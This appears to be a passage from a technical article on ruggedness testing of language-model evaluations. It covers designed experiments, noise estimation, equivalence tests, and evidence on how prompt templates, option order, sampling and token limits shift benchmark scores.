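A design's resolution describes how well it avoids aliasing. In a resolution III design, single-factor effects are not aliased with each other, but some are aliased with two-factor interactions. In a resolution IV design, single-factor effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions either, though those interactions can still be aliased with each other. A design that tests seven factors in eight runs has resolution III, and adding the foldover raises it to IV.

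Testing fewer factors also reduces aliasing. For four factors in eight runs, ASTM recommends using columns A, B, C and E. This gives resolution IV, because all six two-factor interactions fall on the empty columns D, F and G. With three factors, eight runs cover every combination, so nothing is aliased. Some language-model researchers test every combination of a few settings. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports a complete test of three factors on olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the temperature at four levels. Such a test can reveal any interaction among its factors, but not the effects of settings left out.

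Practitioners disagree about how much to trust resolution III designs. Vander Heyden and colleagues say that two-factor interactions in a ruggedness test can be considered negligible. ASTM's 2002 guide explains that interactions tend to be relatively small when the changes in the factors are small or moderate, and that testing more factors is then more informative than testing how they combine. But Box and Bisgaard warn that assuming only single-factor effects matter "can be risky". Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, calls people who test seven factors in eight runs "unwary".

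The chemists' defence is weaker for AI evaluations because it depends on the changes being small. A fourfold difference in the token limit isn't small, and the settings could plausibly interact. Long worked examples could use up space that the answer needs, and a template that asks for a last line in a set format could make the choice of extractor irrelevant. An evaluator can still use the eight-run plan to find settings to investigate further, but shouldn't report that a particular setting matters without checking its aliases.

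### Twelve runs and dummy factors

The twelve-run design follows the same rule as the eight-run one, starting from the row + + − + + + − − − + −. Shifting this row ten times and adding a row of minuses gives twelve runs for up to eleven factors. The last column again shows the invented scores with the interaction between A and C.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
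| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 73 |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 63 |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 73 |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 71 |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 63 |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 71 |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 73 |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 73 |
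| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 73 |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 63 |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 73 |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 71 |

This design also has resolution III, but the aliasing is milder. As Chang and Li explain, effects in designs with 8, 16 or 32 runs are either completely separate or complete aliases, but in designs such as the twelve-run one they can be partial aliases. Each interaction appears at one third of its strength in every column except those of its own two factors. In the example, A and C again have effects of +6 and −4. The interaction of 4 points now appears as +1.3 in columns D, G and I, and as −1.3 in B, E, F, H, J and K, whether those columns hold settings or are empty. The apparent effect of the temperature has shrunk from 4 points to 1.3.

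Only seven of the eleven columns have settings assigned to them. The other four, H to K, are dummy factors. The signs in these columns tell the tester to do nothing, so any apparent effect must come from chance or from interactions among the real factors. In this example, the dummies have apparent effects of 1.3 points up or down. The temperature's effect is no larger, so the evaluator has no reason to suspect it. The token limit's effect is 4.5 times as large, and the extractor's is three times as large. (How large an effect must be before it counts as real is a separate statistical question.)

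Vander Heyden and colleagues recommend at least three dummy factors for estimating noise. By that standard, eight runs are enough for four factors, but seven factors need twelve.

Twelve runs have another advantage when only a few factors matter. Box and Bisgaard point out that for each of the 165 ways to choose three of the eleven factors, the twelve runs include all eight combinations of levels, with four of them repeated. The eight-run design can't guarantee this. For example, it includes only four of the eight combinations of token limit, extractor and temperature, so it can't separate the effect of temperature from the interaction between token limit and extractor. With twelve runs, an evaluator who finds three factors that seem to matter can look for interactions among them in the same scores.

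Box and Bisgaard illustrate the design with an experiment on surface defects in car instrument panels. The experiment tested ten factors and left one column empty. Three of the ten had effects clearly larger than the noise.

Adding runs reduces the noise in each effect, but ASTM's 2002 guide advises moderation because larger designs take longer and give the tester more chances to set a factor wrongly. A mistake in one run affects every estimated effect. For example, if a misconfigured run in an eight-run design scores 8 points too low, all seven effects shift by 2 points. To test more factors, the guide suggests running a second eight-run design, perhaps including the most important factors from the first. Vander Heyden and colleagues consider more than 24 runs impractical.

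### Changes during the test

The calculations above assume that nothing else changes between the first run and the last. In a chemistry laboratory, however, a chromatography column can age during the runs. In an AI evaluation, the company hosting the model might update it, or its servers might become busier and cause more timeouts.

Suppose an evaluator does the eight runs in the order of the table, and halfway through the provider replaces the model with a version that scores 4 points lower. Three of the four runs with a strict extractor come before the change, and only one comes after it, so the estimated effect of the strict extractor is 2 points too high. The estimated effects of the temperature and the worked examples are also 2 points too high, and the estimated effect of the provider setting is 2 points too low.

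ASTM recommends doing the runs in random order, so that a gradual change is unlikely to line up with any one factor. When a factor is hard to change, it is convenient to finish all the runs at one level before starting on the other. But if the model changed between the two halves, the estimated effect of that factor would include the entire 4-point drop. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise at least a minimal check for drift when runs are grouped this way.

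Random order doesn't show whether a change took place. For that, Vander Heyden and colleagues recommend extra runs at nominal settings, at least one before the design and one after it, and preferably some in between. If these scores drift, the tester can correct the others. For the i-th of p runs between two nominal ones, the correction is

corrected score = measured score + first nominal score − [(p + 1 − i) × nominal score before + i × nominal score after] ÷ (p + 1).

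For example, if the nominal score falls from 70 before the eight runs to 66 after them, the formula estimates that it was 68.2 during the fourth run and adds 1.8 points to that run's score. The formula assumes that the runs are evenly spaced and that the nominal score changes at a steady rate. It therefore suits gradual drift, such as that of an ageing column, better than a sudden change, such as a company replacing a model overnight. After a sudden change, it would be safer to repeat the runs on one version of the model than to correct their scores. Nominal scores also vary by chance, so a difference of a point or two may not be drift.

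Dummy factors can also help protect against drift. When the runs follow the order of the table, a steady drift affects some columns of a design more than others. To find those columns, Vander Heyden and colleagues multiply each sign in a column by its run number and add up the results. In the twelve-run design, column A totals 0, so a steady drift doesn't affect it, while F totals −28, E −18 and G −16. Assigning the dummies to F, E and G keeps most of the drift away from the real settings. But those dummies then measure drift as well as noise, so the tester shouldn't use them to judge the other effects.

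Unlike most chemists, AI evaluators can also alternate between set-ups, using a harness to send the same question under all eight within a few minutes before moving on to the next question. A change in the hosted model would then affect all the set-ups almost equally. Alternating is harder with agents, whose tasks can take hours.

### Small designs in language-model research

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) report the closest published study to a ruggedness test on language models. They tested fifteen instructions that people commonly add to prompts, such as "Think through this step by step." They measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 200 school-level word problems from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark.

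A Plackett–Burman design can test fifteen instructions in sixteen runs, but every run except the last would switch on eight instructions at once. Long prompts with many instructions tend to confuse models, so Xie and colleagues used exactly three per prompt. This leaves 455 possible prompts, from which they chose 21 using an algorithm. Each instruction appeared in about four prompts, and the algorithm was also designed to make every pair of instructions appear together about equally often. Since every prompt had three instructions, including one meant leaving out another, so the results compare the instructions with each other and not with an empty prompt.

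Xie and colleagues built and compared several versions of the 21-run plan. Results from all three versions they had tuned with a small pilot experiment showed that two instructions lowered accuracy. One told the model to define variables and set up equations first, and the other told it to organise the information in a table or list. Earlier research had recommended both techniques. The researchers then tested each plan's predictions on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with no added instructions. For eight of the nine plans, combining the three instructions ranked worst lowered the score by 4.2 to 7.1 points. Combining the three ranked best never raised it by more than 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

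This is good evidence that about twenty runs can identify harmful instructions with large effects, but weaker evidence that the balanced plans were worth the extra effort. A randomly chosen set of 21 prompts did about as well on the new problems: its best three instructions raised the score by 1.1 points and its worst three lowered it by 6.7. Xie and colleagues attribute the random set's success to chance and note that its own results gave little reason to trust its ranking of the instructions. But the plan whose selected instructions best explained its own 21 scores was the one that failed to predict a harmful combination.

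The experiment also differed from a ruggedness test in that Xie and colleagues were looking for instructions that improve a prompt, and they kept the rest of the evaluation fixed. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) cover more of the protocol, with eight aspects that include the form of the task and the number of worked examples. They want to choose a good set-up for models still in development, so they judge each set-up by qualities such as whether scores rise steadily as a model trains. They found that using several prompts helped consistently, while the best form of the task depended on the model's size.

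No one appears to have published a Plackett–Burman test of an AI evaluation harness, so evidence about which settings matter must come from studies that varied one or a few settings at a time or ran every combination of a short list.

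## How is a real effect told apart from noise?

Every factor in a ruggedness test will appear to have some effect, because repeated runs of an evaluation rarely give the same score. To decide which effects are real, the tester compares each estimated effect with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance across repeats of the whole experiment.

In the eight-run design, the variance of an effect is half the variance of a single run, as explained above. More generally, if repeated runs of one set-up have standard deviation s, a design with N runs gives

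standard error of an effect = √(4s²/N).

If s is 2 percentage points, going from eight runs to twelve reduces the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.2. Vander Heyden and colleagues call an effect significant if it is larger than t times the standard error. They usually choose t so that a factor with no effect would exceed this limit only 5% of the time. The value of t is about 2 when there is plenty of data about the noise, and larger when there is very little, to allow for a poor estimate of s.

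### Three ways to estimate the noise

The most direct way to estimate s is to repeat runs. The tester can run the nominal set-up several times, or do every run in the design twice. In the second case, s² is the sum of the squared differences between the paired runs, divided by 2N. Vander Heyden and colleagues warn that the repeats must be done on different days. Repeats done one after another miss the variation between days, so s comes out too small and harmless factors look significant. AI evaluators who use a hosted model should take the same care, because the provider's servers may be busier on some days.

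The second way uses dummy factors, the empty columns of the design. To get the standard error, the tester squares their apparent effects, averages the squares and takes the square root. In the invented twelve-run example above, all four dummies had apparent effects of 1.33 points up or down, so the standard error is 1.33 points. For four dummies, t is 2.78, which makes the critical effect 3.7 points. The effects of the token limit (6 points) and the extractor (4 points) exceed it, but the effect of temperature (1.3 points) does not.

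With only three or four dummies, one odd value can distort the estimate of noise. Vander Heyden and colleagues describe a twelve-run test of a method for analysing tablets, with eight factors and three dummies. For one substance, the dummies had apparent effects of −0.5, −0.2 and −2.5 percentage points, which gave a critical effect of 4.7 points. Leaving out the third dummy reduced it to 1.6. No real factor had an effect above 1.1 points, so none was significant at the 5% level either way, but with the third dummy included, the test would have missed a real effect of 3 points.

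An eight-run design with seven factors has no dummy factors. For such designs, Vander Heyden and colleagues recommend a method by the statistician F. Dong, which estimates the noise from the effects themselves. The method assumes that most factors have no real effect, so most of the estimated effects are noise.

They demonstrate it on an assay of the drug phenylbutazone. The seven effects, ignoring their signs, were 0.075, 0.795, 0.860, 0.860, 0.970, 1.035 and 4.945. The calculation has four steps:

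1. Multiply the median effect by 1.5 to get a first estimate of the standard error: 1.5 × 0.860 = 1.29. (The median size of normally distributed noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation, so multiplying by 1.5 recovers the standard deviation.)
2. Set aside any effect larger than 2.5 times this estimate, or 3.2. Noise alone would exceed that limit only about 1% of the time. Here it removes the 4.945.
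3. Square the remaining six effects, average the squares and take the square root. This gives the final estimate, 0.830.
4. Multiply by t, which is 2.45 for six effects, to get a critical effect of 2.03.

Only the age of the standard solution had an effect large enough to pass, so the laboratory needs to control how old the solution is. The other six factors had effects no larger than noise would explain.

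Dong's method fails when most factors matter, because the median effect is then a real one. Suppose seven settings of an AI evaluation have effects of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 points. The median is 4, so the first estimate is 6 and no effect exceeds the cut-off of 15. The final estimate is 3.8 and the critical effect is 8.9 points, so the method finds no significant effects, although four settings probably matter.

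The tablet test shows a milder version of this problem. Many of the factors influenced one of its outcomes, how well the method separated two substances. At the 10% level, five of the eight factors were significant when judged using the dummies, but only two were significant by Dong's method. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise using dummies when more than half of the effects might be real, even though this takes more runs. AI evaluators often have reason to expect that many real effects, since they choose settings they already suspect of changing the score.

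### The noise in a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so an evaluator can estimate its noise from a single run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for questions marked right or wrong. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about

√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and the middle of the accuracy range in Epoch AI's experiment with gpt-oss was 0.77. For these values, the formula gives √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. Using this as s, the standard error of an effect in a twelve-run design is √(4 × 3.0²/12), or about 1.7 points. An effect would have to reach about 3.4 points, or nearly seven questions, to be significant.

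This formula overstates the noise in a ruggedness test. It shows how much scores would vary if every run used a new random sample of 198 questions, but all twelve runs use the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, they raise the scores at both levels of a factor, and the increase cancels out in the subtraction.

Miller separates the two sources of variance, which Wang (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. When every run uses the same questions, only prediction noise can make one run's score differ from another's.

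Suppose a model always answers 67% of the questions correctly, always gets 13% wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20% right. Its average score is 77%, but only its answers to the last group vary between runs. The variance of an answer in that group is 0.25, so s is √(0.2 × 0.25/198), or 1.6 points instead of 3.0. The standard error of an effect in twelve runs falls from 1.7 points to 0.9.

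An evaluator can estimate s for a real model by running one set-up twice and counting the questions whose marks differ. If D of the n questions differ, s is about √(D/2) ÷ n. With 20 differences among 198 questions, s is about √10 ÷ 198, or 1.6 percentage points. Wang shows that marks on individual questions give a far more precise estimate of noise than total scores do. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual marks.

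This shortcut works only if chance affects each question separately. If an overloaded server causes thirty requests to time out in one run, the total score will change much more than the formula predicts. Comparing total scores from different days is therefore still useful.

### Calculating the effect question by question

The evaluator can also calculate a factor's effect on each question. In a twelve-run design, every question has six marks at the high token limit and six at the low one. If the model answers a question correctly five times at the high limit and three times at the low one, the token limit's effect on that question is 5/6 − 3/6 = +0.33. The average of these effects over all 198 questions is exactly the same as the effect calculated from the total scores. But the evaluator now also has 198 separate values, whose spread gives a standard error:

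standard error = standard deviation of the question effects ÷ √n.

Miller recommends this calculation for comparing two models that answered the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two levels of a setting. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst compares only their total scores. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

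Question effects can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that compressing a model, which makes it cheaper to run, does not hurt its performance. In 145 of its 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had identical total scores, but in 128 of those 145 they answered different questions correctly. Some of these differences may be ordinary prediction noise, but an identical total is weak evidence that nothing changed.

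### These questions, or others like them

A standard error based on repeated runs supports a conclusion about the questions in the benchmark, but a conclusion about other questions like them needs a standard error based on how much the effect varies from question to question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for scores, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

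The two standard errors are about the same when a factor affects every question equally, but differ when it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a new prompt template turns 20 of a model's wrong answers right and 20 of its right answers wrong. Its net effect on these 198 questions is zero. But a different set of 198 might contain more questions of one kind than the other, and the standard error for such a set is 3.2 points.

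NIST compared the methods using results from 22 models. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple formula gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than necessary. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Wang argues that most evaluations should not measure prediction noise alone, because people care about a model's underlying ability, not particular questions. A ruggedness test of a fixed benchmark is usually an exception, because the next laboratory will use the same 198 questions and the tester wants to know whether that laboratory's score will differ. But a broader claim, such as that strict answer extraction lowers scores on science questions in general, needs a standard error that also includes the noise from the choice of questions.

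More runs can't fully make up for a small number of questions when the claim is broad. In Miller's example, which uses 198 questions and assumed values for the noise, two models must differ by 13.2 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points, and even unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

Related questions weaken the evidence further. If a benchmark has several questions about each passage of text, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions instead of from individual questions. For DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this made the standard error three times as large.

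### How much agents vary when nothing changes

Agents have more opportunities to vary than models answering a single question, because each step depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. It tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

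Across ten unchanged runs of each configuration, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Many published improvements are no larger than these gaps.

Those runs were at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always choose the most probable next piece of text, but small differences in computer arithmetic and in how a server groups requests can change the choice. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and the standard deviation was higher in four. Two runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that wrote "Let me search" searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place,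 while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The simple formula, with n = 500 and each configuration's own average score, gives 1.7 to 2.2 points and overestimates the standard deviation in all twelve cases. As with GPQA-Diamond, the formula includes variation from the choice of tasks, but the tasks stayed the same.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs nine runs of each set-up for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. By the same calculation, a balanced twelve-run design, with six runs at each level of each factor, could detect effects of about 2.4 points for every factor.

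Some settings had effects far larger than this. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the model DeepSWE-preview's score in the nano-agent scaffold from 20.4% to 31.4%. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym at the same temperature, so a single run in each scaffold would have revealed the difference.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The main objection to the classical test is that a careless experiment can give a reassuring result. A tester who uses few questions and few runs will have large standard errors, so hardly any effect will be significant. The tester may then report that the evaluation is rugged when the experiment had too little data to detect most effects.

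This is a common mistake in other sciences too. Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of research papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one.

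Both papers recommend an equivalence test. The tester first sets the tolerance, the largest change in score that would not matter. After the runs, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for each effect and calls a factor harmless only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Halsey explains that the interval is 90% because the procedure is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one for effects above the upper limit and one for effects below the lower limit. Lakens notes in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) that this procedure wrongly rules out a meaningful effect no more than 5% of the time in the long run.

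Suppose an evaluator sets a tolerance of 2 points for GPQA-Diamond, and a twelve-run test finds that the prompt template has an effect of +0.6 points. With the standard error of 1.7 from the simple formula, the 90% interval is 0.6 ± 1.64 × 1.7, or −2.2 to +3.4. The effect is far from significant, but it could easily be larger than 2 points. This experiment cannot show that any factor is harmless, because its intervals are 5.6 points wide and would have to fit within the 4 points between −2 and +2.

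With the standard error of 0.9 for these questions alone, the interval is −0.9 to +2.1, which still extends slightly too far. Doing each of the twelve runs twice reduces the standard error to 0.65. If the estimated effect stays the same, the interval becomes −0.5 to +1.7, and the evaluator can call the template harmless. The table adds three other factors from the same imaginary 24-run experiment.

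| Factor | Effect (points) | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Conclusion with a tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | +6.0 | +4.9 to +7.1 | yes | matters |
| Answer extractor | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | yes | real, but may or may not exceed the tolerance |
| Temperature | +1.0 | −0.1 to +2.1 | no | unresolved |
| Prompt template | +0.6 | −0.5 to +1.7 | no | harmless |

The classical test would treat the temperature and the template alike, but the evaluator has good evidence only about the template. Even if a factor had no effect, this experiment would have about an 85% chance of showing that it is harmless, compared with about 41% for twelve runs. Evaluators should calculate this chance before they start. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* describes a published comparison that would have needed 2,730 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points, nearly three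 times as many as it used.

The same method is more useful for some of the agent results. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference that Bjarnason and colleagues report is not significant. Their ten runs at each temperature give a 90% interval of about −0.8 to +1.4 points for the difference. An evaluator who had set a tolerance of 2 points beforehand could therefore call this temperature change harmless for this model, scaffold and set of tasks.

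An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a tolerance of 10 points to check whether the two languages were equally difficult. Four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve models that scored above the minimum passed the equivalence test. That tolerance may suit a check on difficulty, but it would be far too wide for comparing leading models whose scores are 3 points apart.

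There is no general rule for choosing the tolerance. Tomek and colleagues say it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and they ask researchers to justify their choice openly. Testers should choose it before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could widen it until every factor passes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tested methods that make models cheaper to run, and set a limit of 0.3 points on a 7-point quality scale before the experiment. It also included two comparisons in which nothing had changed. Both came out as equivalent, as they should, and so did two of the five real changes. Ruggedness testers could also include comparisons in which nothing has changed.

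### Why chemists accept more false alarms

A test of many factors is likely to produce some false alarms. If seven factors have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is up to 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models, where four models form six pairs and the chance of at least one false claim is about 26% if the six tests are independent.

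Statisticians often use a stricter limit to reduce false alarms. The one in Dong's method raises the critical effect for the phenylbutazone assay from 2.03 to 3.30. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise against using it in ruggedness tests because it makes the tester miss many more real effects, and a missed effect means a fragile method passes as robust.

The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. A false alarm about the prompt template leads evaluators to do a few extra runs to check it, or to standardise a setting they could have left alone. If the test misses a real effect of the token limit, people may go on comparing scores from different limits and attribute the difference to the models. Requiring evidence that a factor is harmless guards against this, because testers must still treat a factor they have barely examined as one that might change the score.

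## Which settings move scores on question-and-answer benchmarks?

On question-and-answer benchmarks, the largest measured changes in score come from settings that prevent the harness from reading a model's answer, such as a token limit that is too low or an extraction pattern that doesn't fit. These can change a score by 80 percentage points. Harmless changes to a prompt's wording usually change it by a few points, and for some recent models the effect is too small to detect. Most of the evidence comes from studies that varied one setting at a time, and many of them ran each set-up only once.

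### Template and wording

Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed prompt details such as letter case, spacing and separators without changing the meaning. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they found that open-weight models can be highly sensitive to such changes, and that a score from a single format may therefore misrepresent a model. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in accuracy between paraphrases of the same instructions and argued for testing with several prompts. Both studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

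Habba, Arviv and colleagues built *DOVE*, a 2025 collection of 250 million model answers, from 7,800 multiple-choice questions. They combined 13 wordings of the instructions, 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 option orders, and either no worked examples or five, which gives 6,552 possible prompts for each question. To isolate one setting, they averaged over all the others, much as a balanced design does with far fewer runs. Mistral 7B's scores with the best and worst wordings of the instructions differed by 8 points. All the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, partly because testing closed models on this scale would have cost too much.

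*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including two leading commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks whose questions were changed in four ways. For each kind of change, it measured the drop from the original score to the score on the worst version, then averaged this drop over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
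|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, deleted words, odd spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Stray quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The typing errors show how models cope with careless users, but a competent evaluator would not add them to a benchmark. The paraphrases are closer to a ruggedness test. But each version ran only once, so picking the worst of several exaggerates their effect. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the worst of three identical runs would score, on average, 1.4 points below the true mean. This variation could easily explain the 0.4 points for Claude, though probably not the 5.7 points for GPT-5.

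Evaluators often change the system message. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with ten harmless system prompts, such as instructions to be concise or to check answers carefully. Each model answered questions from GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The standard deviation of a model's average score across the ten prompts ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points.

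Much of this could be chance. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per benchmark. If a fifth of the answers were determined by chance, as in the GPQA-Diamond example above, repeated runs with one prompt would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points on each benchmark. The average of three benchmarks would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about half the largest value Song and colleagues observed.

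The MMLU-Pro scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, varied across prompts by more than chance can explain. It scored between 71% and 77% with eight of the ten prompts, but only 51% and 45% with the other two. The corresponding prompts for GPQA gave 58% and 62%, both above the model's average on that benchmark, so testing them only on GPQA would not have revealed the problem. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 79% and 83% on MMLU-Pro with all ten prompts.

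*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a 2026 ICML paper on engineering benchmarks, also found that the effect of a prompt depends on the task. In a reproduction of four benchmarks, prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task. The paper also reports that o4-mini's score on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, fell from 74% to 38% without tools. That drop is much larger than the prompt effects, but removing the tools changes the task.

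A faulty template can lower scores even more. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The template for one benchmark, CyberMetric, shows the answer format with a literal placeholder, which four of the ten models mishandled. Two returned mostly empty responses, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions. These four scored up to 91 points lower than other models, and removing the placeholder restored valid answers for all of them.

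### Worked examples, option order and sampling

Worked examples show a model both how to solve the problem and how to format its answer. Habba and colleagues found that adding five examples made scores vary less from prompt to prompt, but large differences remained.

The order of the examples can also change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the same five examples in five different orders. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, with the examples' original order scoring lowest. The 34-point gap is too large to be noise, but the test covered only one small model and five of the 120 possible orders.

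The order of the answer options affects the scores of models that tend to choose a particular position. For example, a model that tends to choose the first option will score higher when more of the correct answers come first. In DOVE, the accuracy of one OLMo model on the HellaSwag benchmark ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. One of the option orders always put the correct answer first, which may help explain this range. No careful evaluator would use that order, so the range is better evidence about the model than about the benchmark. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) also lists option order and the position of the correct answer among the causes of unstable GPQA-Diamond scores. It tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large reasoning model.

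Shuffling the answer options at random is a more realistic test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. None of the eight models' scores changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, answered 150 questions correctly only in the original order and 158 only in the shuffled order, so its total rose by only eight although 308 results changed. Ku attributes these changes to chance because they were about equally common in both directions.

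Sampling settings seldom have a large effect, but Berriche and colleagues found one exception. The paper introducing CyberMetric specifies a temperature of 1.0, while the published code effectively makes the model choose the most probable text at every step. For Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 marks changed. This was mostly because the model followed the required answer format under only one of the settings. None of the other nine models was affected, so an evaluator who tested the setting on a single model would probably have missed the effect.

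### Token limits

To measure how much cut-off answers lower the score, Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, changing only the token limit.

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Raising the token limit beyond this point had little effect. In a separate run, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 answers and corrected none of the wrong ones. The average response grew by only three tokens, to 293, because a model that has finished its answer doesn't use the extra room.

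*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the accuracy of finished responses from that of responses that were cut off. If a share ρ of responses reach the limit, then

score = (1 − ρ) × accuracy of finished responses + ρ × accuracy of cut-off responses.

With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, these accuracies were 99.0% and 31.8%. The cut-off responses might not have reached 99% with more room, because harder problems tend to need longer answers. But the formula gives an upper bound on the gain. A higher limit can only change the responses that reached the old one, so it can't raise the score by more than ρ, apart from random variation between runs. In Verma's data, 3.0% of responses reached the limit of 512, and doubling the limit raised the score by 1.1 points.

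An evaluator can therefore use the share of cut-off responses to judge whether a token limit is too low, without repeating the test. In *DoubtLess* (2026), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, 13% of runs on AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so a higher limit could have added up to 13 points. On GPQA-Diamond, only 0.3% of runs reached the limit of 24,576 tokens, so a higher limit could have added at most 0.3 points. However, according to Epoch AI, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for the same questions.

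The right token limit also depends on the benchmark. *DiffAdapt* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B's longest responses were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the limit for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced its average accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%. Accuracy fell less on MATH-500, whose problems often have short solutions.

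A token limit can fail for purely technical reasons. SecEval, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, allows five tokens per answer, enough for a letter. But they ran GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The harness then searched the error messages for answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because some messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

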